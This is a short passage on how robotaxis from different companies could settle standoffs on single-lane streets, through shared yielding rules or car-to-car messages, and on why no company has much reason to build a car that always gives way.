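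Random waiting decides who goes first at a junction, but on a street with room for only one car, one car has to reverse and lose time so the other can pass. Companies could agree on a rule, such as that the car nearer to a passing place backs up, or let their cars exchange messages. Either would settle the encounter without making any car bolder or more timid. A car that always gave way to other robotaxis would also avoid most deadlocks, but its passengers would arrive later than everyone else's, so no company has much reason to be the first to build one.
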